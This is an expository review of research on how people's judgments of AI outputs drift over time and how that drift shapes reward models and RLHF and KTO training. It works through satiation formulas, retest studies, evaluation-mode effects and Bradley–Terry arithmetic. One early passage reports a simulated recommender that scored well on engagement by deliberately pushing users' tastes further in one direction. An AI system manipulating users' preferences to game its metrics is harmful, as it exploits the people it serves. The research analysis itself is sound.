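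The formula produces cycles when a recommender keeps offering the item with the highest predicted rating. At first the item is better than expected, and the person likes it more each time. Expectations catch up, and eventually a small random disappointment lowers the next rating. Expectations are slow to fall, so the following rating disappoints too, and interest drops almost to zero. Once expectations have fallen far enough, something else can surprise the person, and the cycle starts again. The researchers found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature, so they treat them as a prediction to test and a possible sign that the formula is wrong.

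The simulations also showed that a developer who judges recommenders only by engagement and variety may choose one that manipulates people's tastes. The researchers built a recommender that detected which way a simulated person's taste was moving and offered only items further in that direction. When mere exposure changed people's tastes, it scored higher than a standard recommender on both measures because it deliberately shifted those tastes.

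### Tiring and recovering

None of these formulas describes someone who tires of a thing and recovers after a break. Liu Leqi and colleagues proposed one in 2021 under the name rebounding bandits. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is one in which a program must repeatedly choose among options and learn from the rewards. In their version, each option has its own level of satiation s, which rises when the person gets that option and fades when they don't. Without random noise, it is

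enjoyment = base value − k × s

next s = g × (s + 1) if the person gets the option now, or g × s if not

Here k is how much each unit of satiation lowers enjoyment, and g is the share of satiation that carries over to the next day. Suppose a joking reply has a base value of 7, k is 2 and g is 0.5. If Ana gets one every day, her enjoyment is 7, 6, 5.5 and 5.25 over the first four days, and it eventually levels off at 5. If the assistant instead skips days five and six, her enjoyment of a joke on day seven is about 6.5. An assistant that follows this formula could therefore space out its jokes rather than give them up.

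Leqi and colleagues showed that when all options wear out and recover in exactly the same predictable way, the best strategy is always to choose the one that is most enjoyable now. When options differ in how they wear out and recover, the program has to plan ahead and may need to hold back a favourite so that it can recover.

The evidence for all these formulas is thin. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* tested its three formulas only on simulated people, as Leqi and colleagues did with their learning method. A 2021 model of music listening uses an update with the same form as the mere-exposure formula, but a good match with listening records wouldn't prove that exposure increases liking, because people with lasting tastes also tend to play more of what they played last week.

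Kirk and colleagues fitted straight lines to real ratings, which describe the change in liking but don't explain it. On a straight line, the warm models' 11-point lead would disappear after about 32 sessions, and people would prefer the cool models by 3 points at session 40. The hedonic adaptation formula, with g at 0.05 and a baseline that favours neither style, gives the same lead as the straight line at session 20, about 4 points, but the warm models are still 1.5 points ahead at session 40. The satiation formula predicts that the warm models should have regained some of their appeal on Mondays, after two days without a conversation. Researchers could check this in the existing data.

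## How stable people's judgments of AI outputs are

Participants in the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues rated a new conversation every day, so the replies changed as well as people's taste. Researchers can hold the replies fixed by showing a person the same output twice. A few studies of AI outputs have done this, mostly to check label quality.

Two ratings of the same output can differ because of inconsistency or drift, and only the direction of the changes can distinguish them. Suppose five people score a reply again a week later, and their scores change by +2, −2, +1, −1 and 0. The average size of a change is 1.2 points, but the changes cancel out, so this is inconsistency. If the changes are −2, −2, −1, −1 and 0, the average size is still 1.2, but the average score has fallen by 1.2, which is drift. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a study reports only how often people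 repeated their answers. If it reports the average size of the changes, they at least know that the net shift can't be larger.

### Identical replies with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a public dataset in which people talked to language models and scored the replies out of 100. They found 136 pairs in which the same person had scored replies to near-identical prompts at least 15 points apart. In 70 of these pairs the prompt was the same but the reply was not, so the different scores may have been reasonable. When they also required the same reply from the same model, 44 pairs remained, with scores that differed by 15 to 90 points and by 35 on average.

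They sorted the 44 cases into four classes:

| Class | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real opinion | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" (10, 50 and 100) | 25 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms an opinion on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model (87 and 54) | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: the person misreads or misunderstands | A reply that only repeats the user's message (47 and 1) | 4 |
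| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement (63 and 85) | 1 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, he reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

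The classification depends heavily on the researchers' reading of each exchange. They classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of any preference a person might have about them. They acknowledge that others might classify the cases differently. The 44 cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for their large differences in score and do not report how many identical replies received similar scores.

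They also don't report how much time passed between the ratings. In one case, the user's message was "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", and the reply was about investing. Someone is unlikely to have had this exact exchange on two different days, so the two copies may have appeared minutes apart or even side by side, which would leave no time for adaptation. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, so some people may have left the control in the middle.

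The scheme also has no class for a real preference that has changed. It uses stability over time as a mark of a genuine preference, so Ana would fail the test if she had really come to find the chatty reply tedious. A researcher who went by the content of the reply would probably call hers a constructed preference, and might then give less weight to the ratings that show how the style becomes tedious over time.

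### Does filtering remove error or a kind of rater?

The most striking result in the same paper comes from another dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing each person's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

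inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this gap as the shift in average ratings that filtering produces. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

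Filtering also changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from simulated votes by panels of five raters, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff. The detailed results list 17 changed verdicts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when drawn only from the less consistent half. A small shift can move a prompt near the cutoff to the other side, so the percentage would probably be lower with larger panels or clearer cases.

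Whether filtering removes error depends on what the ratio measures. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from mild to horrific. A strict rater gives them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and a lenient rater gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 16 and 800. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are about 0.02 and 0.8. The lenient rater looks far less consistent, although she put the prompts in a sensible order and might give the same numbers next week. The strict rater's ratings look alike because the scale stops at 100. Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore come from the formula.

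Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, politics, religion and personality hardly predicted a person's inconsistency. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore doesn't remove an obvious demographic group, but it does remove a disproportionate number of lenient people. The researchers interpret lenient ratings as less reliable. A retest with identical prompts would be a fairer check of reliability. If lenient raters repeated their scores as consistently as strict ones, the filter would be removing a point of view. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

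Adaptation could produce the same pattern. Someone who rates cruel prompts at 80 at first, and at 40 after reading many of them, has widely spread ratings and a low average. The filter would probably drop her and keep people whose standard stayed the same. That may be the right choice for harm, where the standard should not move, but the data would record her as unreliable when her standard had in fact drifted. The analysis does not use the order of each person's ratings, so it can't show how many people drifted.

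### Asking again after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one of the replies drew on stored facts about the participant. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

They preferred the same reply in 51 of the 75 cases (68%). When they had first called a reply "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), and when they had called it "slightly better", in 17 of 29 (59%). Someone answering at random would match an earlier choice only about 41% of the time, rather than 50%, because people could also answer "about the same", which they did for 18% of pairs in the main study. It is plausible that people repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones, but with so few answers the difference could easily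 be due to chance.

A fixed preference with random noise could produce 68% agreement. Ignoring ties, a person who picks her favourite reply 80% of the time has a 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 chance of picking the same reply on both days. People who made no random errors but changed their minds on 32% of the pairs would give the same figure, so it doesn't show whether anyone's taste changed in the three days.

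If people had begun to tire of personal touches, most changes in their choices should be from the personalised reply to the plain one. If the changes were noise, and people had at first chosen the two kinds of reply about equally often, there should be about as many changes in each direction. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does not report the direction of the changes, although the researchers must have the data.

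The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences because slight ones were less consistent. This left 291 pairs. The restriction should reduce noise, but it could also obscure changes in taste. When a novelty wears off, a strong preference may become slight before it disappears, and discarding slight preferences would hide that stage.

### Hidden repeats within a task

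Other researchers have repeated items within the labelling task without telling the raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar pairs of AI replies were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the two replies in the opposite order.

Of the 24 repeats, people gave exactly the same rating in 16 for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. All the other ratings changed by one point. Overall similarity ratings therefore changed by an average of a third of a point across the 24 repeats. Their mean could have drifted by at most that much, and only if all eight changes went in the same direction, but the study does not report the direction of the changes.

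These results also show that people can disagree with one another while each remains consistent. Raters repeated their own judgments most often when judging meaning, but agreed with one another least about it. They seem to have had different standards and kept to them. But it was easy to be consistent in this task, because the repeats came soon after the originals and judging whether two texts are alike offers little pleasure that could fade.

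Irritation is closer to the reactions that adaptation should change. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* is the only one of these studies designed to measure drift. Two of its authors, labelled A1 and A2, each judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

A1 gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and A2 to 67. A1 changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying", a net decrease of one. A2 changed two to "annoying" and none from it, which is too few to show a trend. Most of the other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

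However, these repeats could easily have missed the drift. Annotator A2's rate of annoyance with phrases from 2026 nearly doubled from one batch to the next, but each repeat stayed within one batch, so none compared the two. Even if they had compared them, the rise of 4.4 percentage points would have changed only three or four labels out of 80.

There is also slight evidence that A1 became more sensitive. A1 found about 11.5% of the 2026 phrases annoying in each batch. Among the 2019 phrases, A1 found none of 143 annoying in the first batch and four of 100 in the second. If A1 were equally likely to find a 2019 phrase annoying in either batch, all four would be in the second only about 3% of the time. The second batch also had a larger share of 2026 phrases, which both annotators found annoying more often. The experiments on threatening faces suggest that this should have made A1 more tolerant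 of borderline cases.

A1 reported becoming more sensitive, which may have come from repeated exposure or from learning what to look for, since the researchers analysed the first batch before labelling the second. Someone who only reads many papers might not change in the same way. The balance in A1's hidden repeats is also evidence against any large change within a batch.

### When raters change their minds about the model

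A rater's preferences could also shift because her expectations of the model change. The closest test comes from self-driving cars. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to choose between simulated driving clips. Each pair showed the same route driven legally, once quickly and once more cautiously.

Before choosing, one group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. The researchers told everyone that their answers would help improve the car. They recruited 259 people, dropped those who failed attention checks, and kept 46 in each group.

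People who had seen a short video of a crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen one of safe driving (p = 0.015). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would choose more cautiously about two times in three. However, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The result is good evidence that a short video can change preferences, but weaker evidence about how much it changes ordinary labels.

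Dandekar and colleagues explain changes in people's judgments with a preference model in which people judge an action partly by what they think the agent will do next. In an example from the paper, a risky move either gains or loses 10, while a safe move earns nothing. A rater who thinks the agent has an 80% chance of success values the risky move at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6, and prefers it. If she sees the same thing but thinks the chance is 40%, she values the risky move at −2 and prefers the safe one.

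Expectations affected people's choices, but in the opposite direction from what theories of the reference point predict. People who saw the crash chose the fast, legal driving less often, although contrast with a crash should have made it look safer. Kőszegi and Rabin's account also predicts that people who expect safe driving will choose more cautiously, because they should feel the extra risk of the fast clip as a loss. The videos seem to have changed people's forecasts of what the car would do more than their standard for good driving. The crash may also simply have put accidents in people's minds.

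Raters of text could behave similarly. A rater who thinks an assistant is bad at arithmetic may prefer that it recommend an accountant, then prefer that it attempt the tax calculation once she has seen it improve. Her labels would drift for a good reason. Dandekar and colleagues suggest keeping raters' beliefs up to date by showing them the current system's behaviour between rounds of training. Their simulations only partly support this. For agents that made 30% or 50% of their moves at random, preferences based on the agent's true skill gave the best results. For an agent that made 10% of its moves at random, preferences based on an assumption of perfect skill worked better.

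### What public datasets leave out

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because both datasets include similar prompts rated by the same person. They note that more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items, reworded items or timing information their checks require, and that people rarely rate the same output twice.

If a dataset doesn't identify its raters, researchers can't tell whether one rater became stricter or a stricter rater replaced a lenient one. If it doesn't record the order or dates of the ratings, they can't compare a rater's early labels with later ones. Even with both kinds of information, a downward trend could mean that the later outputs were worse, unless raters saw some early outputs again or saw the outputs in random order.

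Each existing study has only part of what is needed to measure how stable people's judgments are. The Arena votes had dates, approximate voter identities and unchanged models, but visitors wrote new prompts each time. The month-long experiment with warm and cool assistants followed known people, but their conversations were new each time. The retests used identical items, but they included only ten, eight and two people and spanned days at most.

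Those periods are too short to reveal slow adaptation. If standards rose as fast as they did on Arena, three days would increase the share of rejections by only about 0.17 percentage points, or one in roughly 600 votes. A retest of 75 comparisons had almost no chance of detecting this. The retests are mainly useful for showing how much noise a longer study would have to overcome. People changed between about a sixth and a third of their answers, depending on the task, even with little time to adapt.

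## How shifted judgments pass into reward models and trained behaviour

We can work out what a given shift in judgment would do to a model trained on the labels, even without a good measurement of drift. The effect depends less on the size of the shift than on whether it applies equally to all outputs.

### Shifts that cancel

Suppose raters become stricter, so that every reply is worth c points less to them. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so the c points cancel in every comparison and the reward model learns the same thing as before.

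The c points cancel again in the last stage of training. The language model that best balances reward against β times its distance from the starting model satisfies

new odds of A over B = old odds of A over B × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

where the odds are how many times as often the model writes A as B. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO*, which introduces a training method based on prospect theory, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model. Even a reward model trained on absolute ratings could therefore tolerate stricter raters, as long as every reply to a prompt lost the same amount.

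Pooling ratings from different periods breaks this condition. Suppose a model's replies in January are full of headings, and raters give a decent reply 5 out of 7. By June the model writes plain prose of the same quality, but the raters have become a point stricter and give it 4. A reward model trained to predict these ratings learns to score headings one point higher. With β at 0.5, a language model that started with no preference between the two styles would end up using headings about 7.4 (exp(2)) times as often as prose, although no rater ever preferred them. If both styles had been equally common in both months, the stricter ratings would have lowered both averages by the same amount.

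Comparisons built from separate ratings have the same weakness if the two ratings come from different dates. The ends of the scale can also hide a real difference between replies. If the scale stops at 7, a very lenient rater who would otherwise give one reply a 7 and a better one an 8 has to give both a 7.

### When the shift is uneven

A higher standard need not lower the value of every reply by the same amount. If losses weigh more than gains, as in prospect theory, it also changes the gap between two replies. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose two replies are worth 4 and 5, raters value each by its distance from their reference point, and losses count double:

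| Reference point | Value of the worse reply | Value of the better reply | Gap | Chance of choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 4.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 6 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 88% |

The reward model still scores the better reply higher, as it must when replies differ in only one quality and raters always value more of it. But it learns a gap twice as large from the raters with the highest standard. With β at 0.5, a language model that initially wrote both replies equally often would, after training, write the better one 88% of the time with the first set of labels and 98% with the last.

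The Arena votes analysed by Chen, Zheng and Zhu show no sign of this strengthening, since the stronger model's share of the decided votes held steady in 2024 while rejections rose. Either losses don't count double in such choices, or something else offset their effect. For example, people may be less sensitive to differences between two replies that are both far below their standard.

When raters judge replies on two qualities, a higher standard can reverse their choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reply A scores 4 for warmth and 2 for accuracy, while reply B scores 2 for warmth and 3.5 for accuracy. Raters add up the gains and losses on each quality, again counting losses double.

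| Expected warmth and accuracy | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 6 | 5.5 | 62% |
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| 4 and 4 | −4 | −5 | 73% |

Raters who expect nothing prefer A, the warmer reply. Once they expect an accuracy of 4, A falls short by 2 and loses 4 points, while B falls short by only 0.5. B then scores 1 and A scores 0, so raters prefer B. This reversal happens once the expected accuracy passes 2.5. If raters also come to expect a warmth of 4, they prefer A again. A developer would need to know which expectations had risen to predict which way preferences would shift.

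If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from the first two groups, raters choose A about 45% of the time overall. The reward model then learns a slight preference for B, which describes neither group.

The later labels are not necessarily worse. If users have also come to expect accurate replies, B is the better reply for them, and the January labels are out of date. But if the raters' standard rose because they use the newest models every day, which most users have never seen, the January labels may reflect users' preferences better.

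### First impressions and lasting weights

A trait can also lose its appeal while expectations about the other traits stay the same. Suppose a new user's liking for a reply is the sum of its warmth and accuracy scores. Reply A has warmth 4 and accuracy 2, and reply B has warmth 2 and accuracy 3.5, so the user prefers A by 6 to 5.5. If warmth counts only 40% as much after a month, the user prefers B by 4.3 to 3.6. A reward model trained only on labels from new users will keep scoring A higher, because its inputs don't include how long a person has used the assistant.

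Training then magnifies the difference. With β at 0.5, each extra point of warmth makes a reply 7.4 times as likely under the early weight, but only 2.2 times as likely under the later one. For two extra points, the factors are about 55 and 5. The four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that warmth loses some of its early advantage, but doesn't show how much weight a reward model should give warmth.

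Fading causes this harm only if it is uneven. If warmth and accuracy lost the same share of their appeal, the order of the replies would stay the same and only the gaps between them would shrink, which has the same effect on training as a larger β. The error can also go the other way if paid raters tire of warmth sooner than users do.

Raters can also rely too much on their first impression of a single reply. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators gave an overall score and marked specific kinds of error. Factual errors and inconsistencies influenced the overall score much less than some other faults did. Annotators also had trouble judging the kinds of error separately, and the researchers suspect that they quickly formed an opinion of a reply and let it influence their other answers. Relying on first impressions would add to the same bias if tone shapes the impression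 and accuracy takes time to check, though the study did not test adaptation.

### Side by side and alone

A rater who compares two replies sees both, while the eventual user usually sees only one. The psychologist Christopher Hsee calls judging options together joint evaluation, and judging one by itself separate evaluation. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), he asked 116 students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller, undamaged dictionary tended to offer more.

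Hsee argues that most people can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot unless they have something to compare it with, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Features that are hard to judge alone therefore gain weight in a comparison. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) describe a direct test in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. Students priced two CD players, one with less sound distortion and the other with room for more discs. Some also learned the range of distortion among players on the market.

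| Information about distortion | How students saw the players | Player with better sound | Player with more room |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Together | $228 | $204 |
| None | One only | $212 | $256 |
| Range on the market | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Range on the market | One only | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once students knew what counted as a good distortion figure. Raters could similarly learn what counts as a good figure from experience with AI models. A new rater may not know whether eight sources is a lot for a research report, but after reading fifty reports she will. When she rates reports one at a time, her ratings would then depend more on the number of sources, even though she cares about sources no more than before.

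Another experiment in the same review indicates how large this effect can be. The researchers asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar test. When students had no information about the test, they gave an applicant who scored 1,100 an average rating of 5.1 and one who scored 1,400 an average of 5.8. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3, so the gap grew from 0.7 points to 5.3. Comparisons should be less sensitive to this kind of learning, because raters can tell that 1,400 is higher than 1,100 without knowing the range of scores.

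Comparisons have the opposite problem, because they exaggerate differences that hardly matter to someone with only one option. In *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004), students imagined having written a book of poems and rated how happy they would be with its sales, from 1 to 9. Some rated four possible sales outcomes together, and the others rated only one.

| Copies sold | Happiness when rating all four | Happiness when rating only this one |
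|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Students who saw all the outcomes rated selling 240 copies 5.2 points higher than selling 80, but the difference was only 0.7 points between groups who each saw one outcome. Seeing the outcomes together did not exaggerate the difference between selling nothing and selling something, which people notice anyway. When the researchers replaced sales with grades, which students already know how to judge, the two sets of ratings were almost identical.

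Hsee and Zhang also tested whether this leads to poor choices. Students could recall a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or recall a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. But among students who were assigned one option without knowing of the other, those who recalled a success were much happier (2.4 on a scale from −4 to 4) than those who recalled a failure (−0.7). The larger chocolate itself gave them no more pleasure than the smaller one.

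In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues later repeated two of the experiments. They found the same pattern for the poetry book, but FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*. The evidence that comparisons exaggerate imagined differences is therefore stronger than the evidence that this effect carries over to every real experience.

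Ratings also depend on the standard people bring with them. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* reports six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc in which products better than a natural reference point looked more attractive when judged alone, while products below it looked more attractive when judged side by side. So if raters' standards rise above the quality of both replies in a pair, their ratings should fall further when they judge each reply alone than when they judge the two together.

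### The same difference with AI replies

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared separate ratings of AI replies with side-by-side choices between them. The two methods disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes cases where the ratings tied but a comparison favoured one reply, so people reversed their preference less often than 58% of the time. Some of the disagreement was also ordinary inconsistency between people, who agreed with one another only about 63% of the time when all of them made comparisons. Some raters gave the denser reply a higher rating but chose the more accurate one in a comparison, as Hsee would expect if accuracy is hard to judge in a reply seen alone.

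The researchers then tested whether this difference affected behaviour. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo label replies with ratings and with comparisons, trained a reward model on each set of labels, and used each reward model to pick the best of several replies from a small language model. When people compared these picks with a reference model's replies, the comparison-based reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-based one by 5.3. When people rated each reply separately instead, the improvements were 4 points for the comparison-based model and 5 for the rating-based one. A reward model can therefore look clearly better or slightly worse than another depending on whether evaluators use the same method that produced its labels.

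Comparisons can favour style over substance. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), AI judges evaluated pairs of replies after the researchers had rewritten the losing one to be more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the replies directly, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. When two replies followed their instructions equally well, judges scoring them separately gave them the same score at least 85% of the time, but judges comparing them called a tie at most 7% of the time. Human raters may be less easily swayed.

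The results of the two studies are compatible if comparison makes every difference more visible, whether or not it matters. *RightDiff* (2026) treats this as a problem for reward models that generate written reasoning before choosing. Such a model may detect a shallow difference and then generate a plausible criterion that justifies rewarding it.

Comparing a reply with a correct one may reveal a wrong dose or date that a user might miss. Such an error can hurt her even if she doesn't notice it, so developers shouldn't collect only separate ratings just because users see one reply at a time. The argument for separate ratings is stronger for tone, since users gain little from a difference in charm that they would notice only by comparing two replies.

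### From a small shift to a large one

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) follow a small shift from the labels to the trained model. Suppose raters would normally choose each of two replies 50% of the time, but a fifth of the labels come from raters in an altered state who choose the first reply 65% of the time. The pooled share is

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53

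To predict 53% instead of 50%, the reward model must raise the gap between the replies from zero to log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. The trained model's odds of writing the first reply then grow by a factor of exp(0.12/β):

| β | Change in the odds | Share of the first reply, if both began equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 times | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 times | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 times | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 times | 92% |

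A shift of three percentage points in the labels can therefore produce a shift of 27 points in behaviour when the penalty is weak. This calculation assumes that the reward model fits the shifted labels exactly and that training reaches the best possible model, and neither is quite true. Training would magnify a genuine 53% preference by the same amount. The danger is greatest when two styles are nearly tied, because a small shift then determines which one the model adopts.

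Developers usually check a reward model by testing how well it predicts human labels that they set aside from training. If those labels come from the same raters in the same period as the training labels, they contain the same shift in judgment. The test would not detect the shift, and a reward model that has learned it will score better than one that has not.

Having many raters may also help less than it seems. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of outputs can make similar errors. For groups of n raters whose answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is

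total raters / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If each gives one label on an evenly balanced question, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, and a three-point difference could easily arise by chance. In this model, correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes a real shift harder to detect and a chance shift easier to mistake for a preference.

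Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider strain rather than adaptation. They hypothesise that raters who work for long periods with distressing material may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support, but they have not measured this effect. Their evidence about working conditions comes mostly from content moderation, and nobody has published the correlation between RLHF raters that their example assumes. The calculation still works for any shift in a consistent direction, and they note that it would also apply to labels from AI judges.

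### Where one score per output fails

These calculations assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly. The model relies on Luce's choice axiom, which states that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. This implies that the odds for pairs multiply along a chain. If people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, they should choose A over C at 6 to 1.

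Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this product rule in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. Llama 3 70B should have beaten its smaller relative Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of their decided votes, judging by how each did against the same other models. It actually won 64.7%. To measure how common this is, the researchers added a multiplier k to the formula:

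log-odds of i beating j = k × (score of i − score of j)

They set k at 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for related ones, leaving out ties:

| Relation between the models | k in votes from 2023–24 | k in votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.17 |

With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The 2025 data have far fewer votes, too few to establish each multiplier separately, but taken together they also contradict the plain formula. A likely reason is that two near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so visitors decide on the few details that differ. Visitors called a tie in 44% of votes between two versions of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. When the details did matter to them, their votes were more one-sided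 than the scores implied.

Slow changes over time don't explain the result. When the researchers gave each model a new score every week, the multiplier for versions only fell from 1.37 to 1.36. The failure also has little effect on the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for it left the order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.9999. However, on held-out votes, the estimated strength of a preference between related models was about 9% too close to even in log-odds.

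Arena shows only two replies at a time, so its votes can't test the axiom's claim about other available options. The researchers tested that claim with four AI judges choosing among three replies, one of them a near-copy of another. If the axiom held, adding the near-copy would take votes from the other two replies in proportion to their shares. But it took votes mostly from its twin, which raised the odds of the dissimilar reply against the twin by about 10%. Within the same prompt, the average effect was only about 3% and could have been zero, so some of the larger effect may come from related models doing well on the same prompts.

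Reward models score single replies rather than whole models, so these failures need not carry over to them. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesise that they do, because two replies sampled from one model to the same prompt are also near-copies. In an older set of human choices between summaries, pairs from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but this result did not hold in the training portion alone. If they are right, a developer who starts comparing more similar replies may see more one-sided choices and wrongly conclude that the raters have changed.

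A reward model's scores also depend on which replies were in its training data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) explain in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when the Bradley–Terry formula can't fit every choice, each reply's score reflects how it did against the replies raters compared it with. Changing the mix of replies can change the scores even if every rater would still make the same choices.

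In another example, a tiny change in the raters reverses the result. Three groups with different tastes each make up about a third of the population. Overall, people choose reply 2 over reply 1, reply 1 over reply 3, and reply 3 over reply 2, each time by about two to one. No single set of scores can represent these circular preferences. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, reply 1 gets the highest score, and if it is slightly larger, reply 2 does. Training would switch completely from one reply to the other if there were no penalty for moving away from the starting model, but with a penalty the switch would be small because the three scores are nearly equal.

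Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with one that takes both replies as input and predicts which a person would prefer. This model can represent such circular preferences, and its predictions depend much less on which other replies were in the data. The language model then learns to produce replies that no competing model's replies would beat on average, which in the example means a nearly even mixture of the three. This solves a problem with the formula but does not help with labels that have drifted.

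### The reference point in KTO

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, seems at first to address moving standards directly, because its formula includes a reference point. It trains a language model on single outputs that people have labelled desirable or undesirable, such as replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and needs neither pairs nor a separate reward model. The value of an output is

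λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀)) if it is desirable

λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The reward r is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model. Training increases these values, so desirable outputs become more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The two λs set how much each kind of label counts.

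The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the current model's outputs, which is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose training has made a reply 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, so r is 2, and z₀ is 0.5. The reply is then 1.5 above the reference point, and this value is the same whether the person who rated it had spent the week with excellent assistants or terrible ones. z₀ is zero at the start of training and changes as the model changes, even if every label is a year old.

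Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the current training batch. It matches each prompt with the output for a different prompt, averages the r values of these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative. *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, describes the reference point in the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but note that a person's reference point would be too, because people give too much weight to outputs they have recently rated. This is only an analogy, since a training batch can mix labels from many people and months and contains no record of what any of them had just read.

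The reference point does help with training. Removing it lowered a model's score by 3.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and by 4 points on school mathematics. But Ethayarajh and colleagues say developers can set z₀ to zero if the starting model has already learned from the same desirable examples. That makes sense if z₀ measures how far the model has moved, but not if it measures what raters expect. Both λs are 1 by default, so losses weigh no more than gains.

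KTO may be more exposed to drift than methods that use comparisons, because comparisons cancel out a shift common to all outputs. If users give a reply a thumbs-up in January and the identical reply a thumbs-down in June because they now expect more, KTO trains on contradictory labels. The same happens if a developer labels only ratings above 4 as desirable, and raters who used to give the reply a 5 now give it a 4.

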